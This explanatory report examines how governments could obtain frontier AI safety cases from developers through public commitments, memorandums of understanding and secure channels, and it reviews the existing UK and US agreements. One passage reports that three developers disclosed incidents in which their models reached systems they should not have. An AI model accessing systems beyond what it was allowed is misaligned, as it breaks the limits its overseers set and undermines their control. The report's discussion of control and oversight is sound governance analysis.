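# Voluntary submission of frontier AI safety cases to governments: commitments, memorandums of understanding and secure channels

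## Safety cases and why governments ask for them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a stated setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and self-driving cars. In nuclear power, rail and petrochemicals, a regulator has to approve the safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate. Over the past few years, researchers, governments and some AI companies have become interested in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that are among the most capable of their day. The developer (the organisation that designs and trains the system) would write down why it thinks the system is safe enough to release, and somebody else would check the reasoning.

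The British government, for one, can ask a developer for a safety case but has no power to demand one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, briefly recommends that governments in this position secure public promises from developers, sign memorandums with them, and build a platform that can receive safety cases securely. Carrying out this advice takes considerable work, and it helps to know first what a safety case contains.

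Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with prescriptive rules. Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to specify design features and check that companies had built them in. After accidents in the 1960s, 70s and 80s, critics objected that this gave a company little reason to examine the safety of its system as a whole. A safety case requires the company to do that examination, and the reviewer presumes the system unsafe until the company convincingly argues otherwise. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the method has since spread to healthcare and high-rise buildings, and safety engineers judge the argument by whether it is "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

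Safety cases are popular, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether they make systems safer. Most practitioners think they work. Critics, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, think they create false assurance because an adequate safety case is very hard to write and just as hard to review.

### The four parts, with an example

Every safety case has a scope (the system and the conditions under which the argument holds), one or more objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments (why the objectives have been met) and evidence (the facts that support the arguments). Buhl and colleagues sketch all four for an imaginary system.

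Their scope describes a neural network with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The developer trained it on web text using 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and then tuned it with human feedback. Anyone with a free online account can use it, and an AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope also includes a margin for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and for additional training using about a tenth of the original computation. Once the system exceeds that margin, the safety case expires and the developer must write a new one.

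The objective defines unacceptable risk as a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year, or one in ten million, that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. If every such event killed exactly 1,000 people, a system at that threshold would cause 10⁻⁷ × 1,000 = 10⁻⁴ expected deaths a year, or one every ten thousand years. The objective is less strict than these figures suggest because it sets no limit on how large the event may be, ignores smaller events, and applies to one system at a time. Ten systems each just under the threshold could together carry nearly ten times the risk. A reviewer would want the developer to defend these choices as well as the tests.

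Nobody can measure a rate of one in ten million years by observation, so the argument has to infer it from things a developer can observe. The sketch uses an inability argument, the specialist term for an argument that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The steps below are slightly simplified.

1. Experts identify a set of capability red lines, such that a system below all of them could not cause a catastrophe of the stated size.
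2. This system is below all of them, and will stay below them within the margin for improvement.
3. Therefore the risk is below the threshold.

Each piece of evidence supports a particular step in the argument. The results of the expert consultation and a report on how the developer searched for risks support the first step. The second rests on capability tests (with the test script attached), a report from outside red-teamers (people who try to make the system misbehave), and a forecast of how much future enhancements will add to the system's capabilities.

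Laying out the argument in steps lets a reader see where it could fail. If the testers used weak prompts and so underestimated the system, step 2 fails but step 1 still holds. If the experts overlooked a route to mass harm, step 1 fails, and more testing against the same red lines will not fix it. Even if both steps hold, "could not cause" in step 1 has to mean "with a probability below 10⁻⁷", and expert consultation is weak evidence for a probability that low. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case with this content would be sound, even for near-term systems. They expect early safety cases to use looser objectives, such as a plain statement that the system poses no unacceptable risk or a capability threshold as a proxy for risk, and to move towards direct measures of risk as methods improve.

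Inability arguments also stop working once a system crosses the red lines. Its developer must then argue that control measures stop it from doing harm, that it can do harm but reliably does not, or that other AI systems have verified it. In 2024, none of these arguments had well-established methods behind it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reasoned similarly that year in *Safety cases at AISI*. Capability tests were enough for the models of the day because those models lacked the abilities needed for the worst outcomes, such as an irreversible loss of human control. More capable models would need other evidence. Models have since become much more capable, but that evidence is still lacking. At the end of November 2026, AISI said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful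 systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government that asks for safety cases now is therefore probably asking for something harder to write than the 2024 sketch.

### What a safety case is not

Developers already publish a good deal about safety, and it is easy to mistake some of it for a safety case.

Safety cases are most often confused with safety frameworks. A safety case concerns one system, while a safety framework is a developer's standing policy for assessing and reducing risk across all its frontier systems. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes a framework as outlining the key risks, how the developer will measure them and what it will do to reduce them. A developer can use its framework in a safety case by arguing that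 the new system stays below every threshold in the framework, but it then also has to show that the thresholds are set at the right level. A developer can follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous system if it set the thresholds too high, and a report that only confirms compliance would not reveal this.

A system card is the report that a developer publishes alongside a model, usually with test results. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably already contain implicit inability arguments, since readers see the scores and infer that they are low enough. They suggest that a first safety case could simply state that inference explicitly. A risk report, a developer's written assessment of the risks of its systems, may come closer to a safety case. Some risk reports may qualify as safety cases, depending on whether the developer commits itself to the conclusion that a particular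 system is safe enough and argues for it.

Model access is a separate arrangement in which a government body tests the system itself, and the developer need not hand over any documents. By December 2025, AISI had two years of testing to draw on, covering cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). **A government can test a model thoroughly without seeing the developer's argument that it is safe.** In the example above, government testers with access could rerun the capability tests and perhaps get higher scores, but they would not learn how the experts chose the red lines, how much improvement the developer had allowed for, or that it had settled on one in ten million as the acceptable risk. They might find a dangerous capability without knowing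 whether the developer had already considered it and judged its safeguards sufficient.

An official who holds a safety case but has no access to the model is no better off, because they must take the test results on trust. Buhl and colleagues would ideally give a review body both the safety case and model access, along with powers to gather information. The written argument helps readers find where they disagree. Two people who disagree about whether a system is safe can discover that they agree about the tests but differ over a threshold. When evidence changes after release, for example because users have found a way round a safeguard, readers can also trace which claims depended on it.

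### The recommendation and its reasons

Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers write safety cases for their next generation of systems, start them early in development, keep them up to date after release, and share them with outsiders, "especially governments". Developers should also commit to holding back future generations of systems until a safety case has passed internal review. Governments should encourage these steps by securing voluntary commitments (public promises that no law obliges a developer to make or keep) and by setting up infrastructure, in particular memorandums of understanding (written statements of how two parties intend to work together, usually not enforceable in court) and a platform for receiving safety cases securely. In the longer term, governments could consider giving developers feedback.

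Buhl and colleagues give reasons for governments to want safety cases, though under a scheme slightly different from voluntary submission, in which developers must submit them but the regulator has no power to penalise developers or restrict a release. Officials would learn what the best current safety practice looks like, which would help them write rules and standards for systems behind the frontier. They would also build up the capacity to govern AI more broadly, and practise reviewing safety cases before their conclusions had regulatory consequences. They could add enforcement powers only if evidence appeared that future models pose serious risk.

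Most of this also applies when companies have no legal duty to submit. An official learns as much from a document that a company volunteers as from the same document sent under compulsion. But while a reporting rule brings in documents from every developer it covers, a voluntary scheme brings them in only from willing developers, who may well be the more careful ones, and only about systems they are comfortable discussing. Standards that officials based on this sample could reflect the practice of the best companies and miss the problems of the rest.

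Governments also have reason to ask developers for safety arguments instead of setting specific rules, because frontier AI changes quickly and nobody understands it well. Specific rules are therefore likely to be wrong or soon out of date, and most of the expertise is in a handful of well-funded companies. Buhl and colleagues conclude that these conditions favour safety cases as a way to assess whether a release poses unacceptable risk. They concede that outsiders can read a rule and see whether a company has kept it, whereas a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and a reviewer who has to rely on judgement may accept a weak one.

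Writing a safety case is mainly paperwork for developers that already manage risk to a high standard. Other developers would have to improve their risk management first. Submitting a safety case may earn developers some trust from governments, customers and users. Governments can reduce the paperwork by supplying templates. For example, AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI produced a *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, which covers the claim that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

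Buhl and colleagues want governments to collect safety cases, but they warn decision-makers not to rely on them until the methods are more robust, because first attempts will be somewhat experimental. They also note that other industries have found that errors and confirmation bias can badly affect a safety case when there is no capable review body. If nobody deals with these problems, Buhl and colleagues write, using safety cases at all may be inadvisable. They do not think developers should wait, however, because writing safety cases is how the methods will improve. A government can learn from the first documents it receives and question them, but it would be unwise to treat one as clearance to release a system. A developer that advertised its submission as a form of approval would be claiming too much.

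### The British and American institutes

AISI is the obvious recipient in Britain. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It now has more than 100 technical staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. It also cannot compel them to disclose a safety case. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents, and that Britain does not require evidence of safety before a release.

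The American counterpart began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards AI's commercial potential, though it kept its testing work, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and remains part of NIST. The new name probably follows from President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

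AISI has worked on safety cases since 2024, but CAISI's published tasks do not include them. Those tasks do include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for dangers such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons. Both bodies have signed agreements with developers, but NIST describes CAISI's relationship with them in terms of testing and research, so an American official who wanted safety cases would have to add them.

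### The order of the work

Buhl and colleagues name the commitment, the memorandum, the platform and, eventually, feedback. They do not list legal protection as a separate task, but they do observe that safety cases will probably contain proprietary and sensitive information, and a developer's lawyers will ask who else could get hold of it before anyone sends a file. That puts the steps in this order:

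1. Commitment: the developer promises in public to share its safety cases with the government.
2. Memorandum: the two sides agree on particulars, such as which systems the promise covers and when the documents are due.
3. Legal protection: the government establishes what it can keep confidential, above all under freedom of information law, which lets the public request documents that government holds, subject to exemptions.
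4. Channel: the government sets up the people, rules and technical systems through which it will receive and store the documents.
5. Review: a person or body with the necessary expertise examines the safety case, reports on its strength and replies to the developer.

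## Securing a public commitment from developers

AI companies have made five main sets of promises to governments since 2023, and none of them mentions safety cases. An official who wants safety cases therefore has to ask for a new promise. The earlier ones are still the best guide to what companies will agree to and why, though several of their clauses contain wording to avoid.

### The commitments so far

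The table puts the two White House texts of 2023 together because they differ only in scope and a few qualifiers.

| Commitment | Company signers | What a government gets | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July and September 2023 | Seven in July, more in September | Public reports on significant new models | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 | A published safety framework, and confidential details "as appropriate" | AI summit in France, February 2025 (framework only) |
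| White House accord, September 2026 | Six | A public roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine or ten, depending on the list | Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks, and non-sensitive test findings | None |

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Each company promised to publish a report on every significant new model it released, covering its safety tests, the model's limitations and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. A company could hold back results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The companies also promised to set up or join a forum for sharing information, and to "engage closely with governments"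 as appropriate, but they did not promise to send officials the unpublished results, which a government would most want to see. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not say how test results would affect the decision to release a model, which a safety case would have to explain.

The July commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means the day of release, this leaves out every new model from a company that is behind the leaders. More companies signed in September 2023, and their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, compares a new model with the company's own most advanced model. If the best model in the industry scores 100 on some measure of ability, and a company whose best model scores 80 releases one that scores 90,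 only the September wording covers the new model. Neither version defines "more powerful", and both leave out a model that is weaker overall but unusually good at, say, biology.

The September version also made information sharing subject to "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". A signer could therefore sign a contract with a business partner to keep something secret and then cite that contract as its reason for not sharing it.

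The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to what a safety case needs. The sixteen signers included Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. According to the archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. Each also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain how it chose them, and check whether its systems had crossed them. It would not develop or deploy a system at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. A developer that did all this would have much of the material for a safety case, including an objective and a defence of it. But no signer promised to write up the safety argument for a particular system or to give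 it to anyone.

Signers in Seoul also agreed to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters in the United States, so their home government is the American one. They could keep their promise without sending anything to the British government, which co-hosted the summit.

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

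1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers involves sending a document to a government official. This is a missed opportunity, because an outside assessment of a developer's controls would be useful evidence in a safety case.

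The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its deadlines before its auditor had examined anything. It could also miss the board meeting without breaking the agreement, because it only has to aim to hold one.

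Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also committed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. All signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. The declaration has no deadlines and no named recipient for the disclosures. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

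It is hard to establish who signed the Paris call and which text they signed, because the published copies differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch copy, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian copy does not. These discrepancies are small, but nobody can hold a developer to a promise without knowing whether it signed and which text. A government should keep one official copy, with a dated list of signers.

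Companies that decline one commitment often sign another. Google and Meta signed the July 2023, Seoul and 2026 White House commitments, but not the Paris declaration. Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four. The American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris declaration, although Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, notes that it remains open to them. Microsoft signed in Paris but not at the White House, even though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch where the signatories agreed the accord. Amazon's Jeff Bezos also attended, but Amazon did not sign the accord. No Chinese company signed either of the 2026 texts.

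### Why developers sign

Companies rarely give their full reasons for signing, so most accounts of their motives are inferred from the terms they accepted and the circumstances. The 2026 accord is the best-documented case. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg discussed it with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch. Administration officials helped shape the text. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but several people gave Politico and Semafor much the same story.

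The accord described in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* has no penalties. It has each company "partner with" an auditor, which presumably means that the company picks its own. If the story is right, one reason to sign early is that whoever writes the draft decides what to leave out, so an official who wants safety cases should bring a draft.

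Developers may also sign to delay or soften regulation. Trump has resisted new safety rules, and he told reporters that AI companies should police themselves and that the accord was "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A promise on such terms burdens a company less than most laws would, and it gives politicians a reason to wait. Zuckerberg, however, called the accord "a start", and the signers accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Ee and O'Brien similarly thought the 2023 commitments could become either a building block for regulation or a blocker to it. Whichever outcome a company hopes for, officials can state in the promise that it does not replace legislation, as the White House did in 2023 when it called the commitments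 "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

Some promises require little extra work because the signers already do what they promise, or are about to. In the July 2023 announcement, seven companies agreed to set up or join a forum for sharing safety practices. Five days later, four of them launched an industry body for this purpose, the Frontier Model Forum, which they had probably been planning when they made the promise. Promising to submit safety cases would require more work, since most developers do not write them now.

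A joint promise also reassures each company that its rivals will bear the same burdens. Zuckerberg told reporters that he wanted an accord "that the whole industry could come to". This reassurance matters more when the promise is hard to keep, for example because it delays a release.

### What a government can offer, and what pressure it has

A government that wants safety cases for frontier AI must first decide whom to invite. It needs the few developers that train the most capable systems, probably fewer than ten. Recent lists of signers are broader. The signers in Paris included Synthesia, which makes AI video, and Hugging Face, which hosts models built by others. Nvidia, mainly a chipmaker, signed the White House accord. Adding such companies makes an announcement look more impressive, but they will submit few safety cases for frontier systems.

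Governments have several things to offer in return:

- **Expertise.** AISI can test a system for dangers that a company may lack the staff to judge, and can comment on a draft safety case.
- **Intelligence about threats.** By July 2023 the US government had already briefed leading developers on cyber security, according to a White House adviser whom Ee and O'Brien cite. Developers have good reason to want such briefings, since foreign states may try to steal their models.
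- **Some comfort about competition law.** Companies that share safety information with rivals may worry about antitrust rules. Ee and O'Brien thought that the White House's public support for sharing might ease this worry. It would not amount to legal immunity.
- **Recognition.** Heads of government can offer a ceremony, and so can a king. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft have signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development. Talks began about two months earlier, after King Charles invited companies and others to a meeting in Scotland.
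- **A say in later rules.** Developers that submit safety cases could comment early on official guidance about how to write them. Officials would have to publish the drafts and hear from other people too, or the companies would in effect write their own rules.

The main source of pressure is the prospect of a law. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A developer that expects compulsory rules may prefer to show first that a lighter arrangement works. Officials can also warn companies directly. In October the American task force told developers to report incidents, adding that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The strength of such a warning depends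 on what the government could do next. The British government is in a weaker position than the American one because most of the developers it needs are American, so AISI's expertise will probably be more persuasive than threats.

A company under scrutiny also has more reason to make a commitment, and officials with a finished draft can act while the attention lasts. The accord's signers agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into other systems, and Mascellino points out that three of them had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems they should not have.

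They can also ask for a principle first and settle details such as dates later, which makes the first signature easier to get. The accord was signed about a week after the state dinner, and the companies agreed dates nine weeks after that. The follow-up meeting may never take place, so the original text should at least include a date for it.

### Wording the promise

The drafter has to settle seven points, and the existing commitments leave most of them vague.

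A commitment could cover systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. This threshold is precise, but outsiders cannot check whether a system meets it, and a developer can make a system much more capable after training. The 2023 comparisons with the industry's or the company's best model require a ranking that people can dispute. Covering every system with a new product name or version number would include some minor models, but anyone could see which systems qualify.

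The public commitment should use the term "safety case" and list its four parts (scope, objectives, arguments and evidence), because a developer that promises only "information about safety" could keep that promise by submitting a system card. The commitment should also require the developer to list whatever it has withheld, so that the reviewer knows what is missing.

The reporting clause of July 2023 applied only to public releases. A model can also do damage while only the developer's staff are using it, and the Paris signers accepted this when they extended their shutdown mechanisms to internal use. Under a thorough commitment, developers would submit a safety case for internal use, public release and any later change that takes a system beyond the limits of its existing safety case.

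A safety case submitted on the day of release is a useful record, but officials cannot comment on it in time to affect the release. It is better for developers to commit to submitting it a set number of days beforehand. A month has a precedent in the United States. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an order under which developers may give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems, though the agencies cannot approve or block a launch. That order concerns model access, but a government could ask for safety cases on the same schedule.

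The commitment should name one body as the recipient. If a developer promises only to share its safety cases with "trusted actors", that could mean a consultant it pays. Britain has to be especially careful here because a promise to share with home governments wouldn't entitle it to safety cases from American companies.

Phrases such as "aim to" and "as appropriate" let the developer judge its own conduct. A checkable promise defines a breach (a missing or late document) and names who will announce it. Publicity is the only penalty for breaking most voluntary commitments, so an unannounced breach carries no penalty. The promise should also bind any company that takes over the signer's models. Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI in September, but by December Stan was listing SpaceX instead of xAI among the six companies.

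The 2023 commitments last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force, but nobody is responsible for deciding when that has happened. Under the Seoul commitments, companies may change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. This rule is sensible because it lets companies adapt their promises but not drop them quietly. A notice period would strengthen it by preventing a developer from withdrawing the day before an awkward release.

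### Many signers or exact terms

A broad promise with many signers sets an expectation for the whole industry. It also reaches developers that would never volunteer for anything demanding, and these may well be the developers a government most needs to hear from. Finally, it reduces companies' fear that they will lose ground to careless competitors if they are careful.

A commitment with many signers is usually vague, because every signer has to accept every clause. In 2023 the seven companies disagreed about whether to let anyone download their models, and the commitments include no guidance on how a company should decide. A precise promise from a few developers avoids this problem. Governments receive actual documents, and officials and developers can find out together whether the deadline is realistic and the template works. But these developers will probably be the most careful ones,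 and they may resent delays that their rivals avoid.

The record does not fit this trade-off neatly. The 2026 accord had six signatories and began with no dates, while the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul agreed to produce a specific document by a specific deadline. They could probably agree on this because each company would write its own framework and choose its own thresholds. The same approach could work for safety cases. Companies with very different views about risk could agree on when to submit a safety case and to whom, while each decided how to argue that its system was safe.

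Officials can also seek more than one kind of promise. The 2023 texts allowed individual companies to make further commitments. A government could ask all frontier developers to accept the principle of sharing safety cases, and invite the most willing to sign a precise clause straight away. It should publish the signatories to each, so that customers and journalists can ask the remaining companies why they have not signed the clause.

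### Rewriting a vague clause

The Seoul clause on confidential sharing is the obvious one to improve because it is the closest to a commitment to give governments information that isn't public. Signers agreed that they "should still share more detailed information" with trusted actors, including home governments, "as appropriate". A developer could send nothing and say that nothing was appropriate, or send one paragraph and meet the requirement for more detailed information. The clause specifies no date or system, so an outsider could never show that a developer had broken it.

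A version for a British government that wants safety cases might read:

> From 1 March 2027, the developer will send the AI Security Institute (AISI) a safety case for every general-purpose AI model that it offers to customers or the public under a new name or version number. AISI will receive the safety case at least 30 days before the model becomes available. Each safety case will contain a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and a list of anything the developer has withheld. One safety case may cover several models if it names them all. On the day of release, the developer will publish the date of submission, and AISI will confirm or correct that date within five working days. The developer breaks this commitment if it releases a model without submitting a safety case or submits one late. The developer may withdraw by giving 90 days' public notice, and the commitment covers every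 model it releases during those 90 days.

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 June. If it submitted the safety case on 2 May, AISI had it for 30 days and the developer kept its promise, but if it submitted on 10 May, AISI had it for only 22 days and the developer broke its promise. A journalist can work this out from the release date and the confirmed submission date without seeing the safety case. Publishing the submission date only on the day of release also keeps competitors from learning in advance that a new model is coming.

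Developers will probably object to the 30 days, which is a long time in a market where rivals release models every few months. They could write most of the safety case while still testing the model. A government could also accept 14 days without changing anything else in the clause. This would leave less time for review, but outsiders could check compliance just as easily.

The new clause also has gaps. A weak safety case satisfies it as long as the four parts are there, because outsiders cannot judge a document they have not read. A developer could also avoid the clause by upgrading a model without changing its name. The clause does not cover models that only the developer's staff use, because the public cannot know they exist. A government that wants safety cases for those models will need a second, confidential undertaking, and will have to rely on the developer to report when its staff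 have started using such a model.

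## What existing agreements between governments and developers provide

Britain and the United States already have agreements with several frontier developers. An official who wants safety cases would probably try to extend one of these before negotiating a new one. The British government agreed memorandums with Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025 and published all four. The American testing centre has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026. Its parent agency, NIST, announced these agreements but does not appear to have published their text.

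No British memorandum requires the developer to submit a safety case, or any other argument that a particular system is safe enough. NIST's announcements do not mention safety cases either, though an unpublished clause of its agreements might. In the table, "unknown" marks points that those announcements do not settle.

| | UK–Anthropic | UK–Cohere | UK–OpenAI | UK–Google DeepMind | US–Anthropic, US–OpenAI | US–Google DeepMind, US–Microsoft, US–xAI |
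|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed 13 February 2025 | Published 16 June 2025 | Published 21 July 2025 | Published 11 December 2025 | Announced 29 August 2024, since renegotiated | Announced 5 May 2026 |
| Text public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Model access for testing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Priority technical access" for AISI | Major new models, before and after release | Before and after release |
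| Documents to be shared | None named | None named | None named, but a possible information-sharing programme | None named, but an exchange of technical information | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safety case required | No | No | No | No | Not mentioned in the announcement | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Confidentiality | No clause | No clause | No clause | Personal data only | Unknown | Unknown |
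| Publication of findings | No clause | No clause | No clause | No clause | Unknown | Unknown |
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding, according to the trade press | Unknown |
| Exit | No term, no exit clause | No term, no exit clause | No term, no exit clause | Lapses after 36 months, no exit clause | Unknown | Unknown |

### The British memorandums

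The British memorandums are mostly about economic growth and public services. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), security research takes up one bullet point, alongside plans to help people find government information online and to support start-ups. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company will try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI belongs to, acts for the government, so it wants services and investment from the same companies it would ask for safety cases. It may hesitate to press them for a document that could delay a release.

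Some security clauses commit the parties to more than others. DSIT and Anthropic "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, through Anthropic's existing partnership with AISI. The terms of that partnership probably matter more in practice than the memorandum, which does not set them out.

Cohere is a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), Cohere and the UK government agree to work together on the science and standards of AI security, which "may include" exploring research with AISI. A joint workshop on standards would arguably satisfy this commitment. Cohere also agreed to give its latest models to researchers on government fellowships, but this does not entitle AISI to test them.

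The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) contains the clause that could most easily accommodate safety cases. Under it, OpenAI and the government will collaborate to understand and reduce security risks, which may include "a new technical information sharing programme". A safety case is technical information, so AISI could propose including safety cases in the programme. But the clause doesn't require anyone to set up the programme, and it doesn't specify documents, dates or which models it applies to.

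Google DeepMind's memorandum goes further, providing for the company to exchange more technical information with AISI, including indicators of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and emerging security risks. These subjects concern AI in general, or at least a developer's whole range of models, so Google DeepMind could regularly brief AISI on all of them without ever arguing that a particular Gemini model is safe enough to release.

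It will also give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The memorandum does not define "priority", which could mean access before the public or only before other outside researchers. It would be clearer if it set a number of days before launch.

AISI and Google DeepMind also have a separate research memorandum. According to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, it covers shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and dedicated work between the two organisations' teams. The announcement summarises the memorandum without reproducing it, so outsiders cannot tell which data the company shares or who decides what to publish.

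The four published texts give developers almost no assurance of confidentiality. Only Google DeepMind's has a clause on handling data, which requires the parties to comply with data protection rules and bars them from processing personal data without a further agreement. A safety case contains test results, descriptions of safeguards and perhaps trade secrets, but very little personal data, so the clause would cover little of it. None of the memorandums specifies how a government would handle a developer's secrets.

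All four memorandums are voluntary and not legally binding. Google DeepMind's lasts for 36 months from the last signature, so it should lapse around December 2028. The others have no end date. None requires a party to give notice before it stops cooperating. A developer could end AISI's access immediately without breaking a legal duty under the memorandum. British access was interrupted in September 2026.

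Each memorandum is also "without prejudice" to binding agreements, meaning that it does not affect them. DSIT and a developer could therefore sign an enforceable nondisclosure contract without changing the memorandum. They may already have signed one, since companies rarely share unreleased products without such a contract, but the memorandums do not mention one.

Other governments have signed similar texts. The memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) signed with Anthropic on 1 April provides for "technical exchanges" with Australia's AI Safety Institute and is not intended to have legal effect. It also allows the parties to set up separate arrangements for specific areas of collaboration, so officials can later negotiate a detailed arrangement, for instance on safety cases, without asking a minister and a chief executive to sign the main text again.

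### The American testing agreements

The American agreements are more clearly about testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Each provides a framework for the US AI Safety Institute to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to evaluate and reduce risks.

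The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart and give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. It is encouraging for anyone who hopes to review safety cases that two developers accepted the idea of official comments on their models. The announcement does not specify whether the comments would be written or arrive before release, or whether the companies had to respond.

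*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memorandums as not legally binding. Such documents usually aren't, but a memorandum that is unenforceable as a whole can still contain a binding clause on confidentiality, so it is hard to be certain about every clause without the text.

By May 2026, the institute, renamed CAISI, had renegotiated its existing partnerships, which MeriTalk identifies as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the changes reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025. Neither the old nor the new terms appear to be public, so outsiders cannot compare them.

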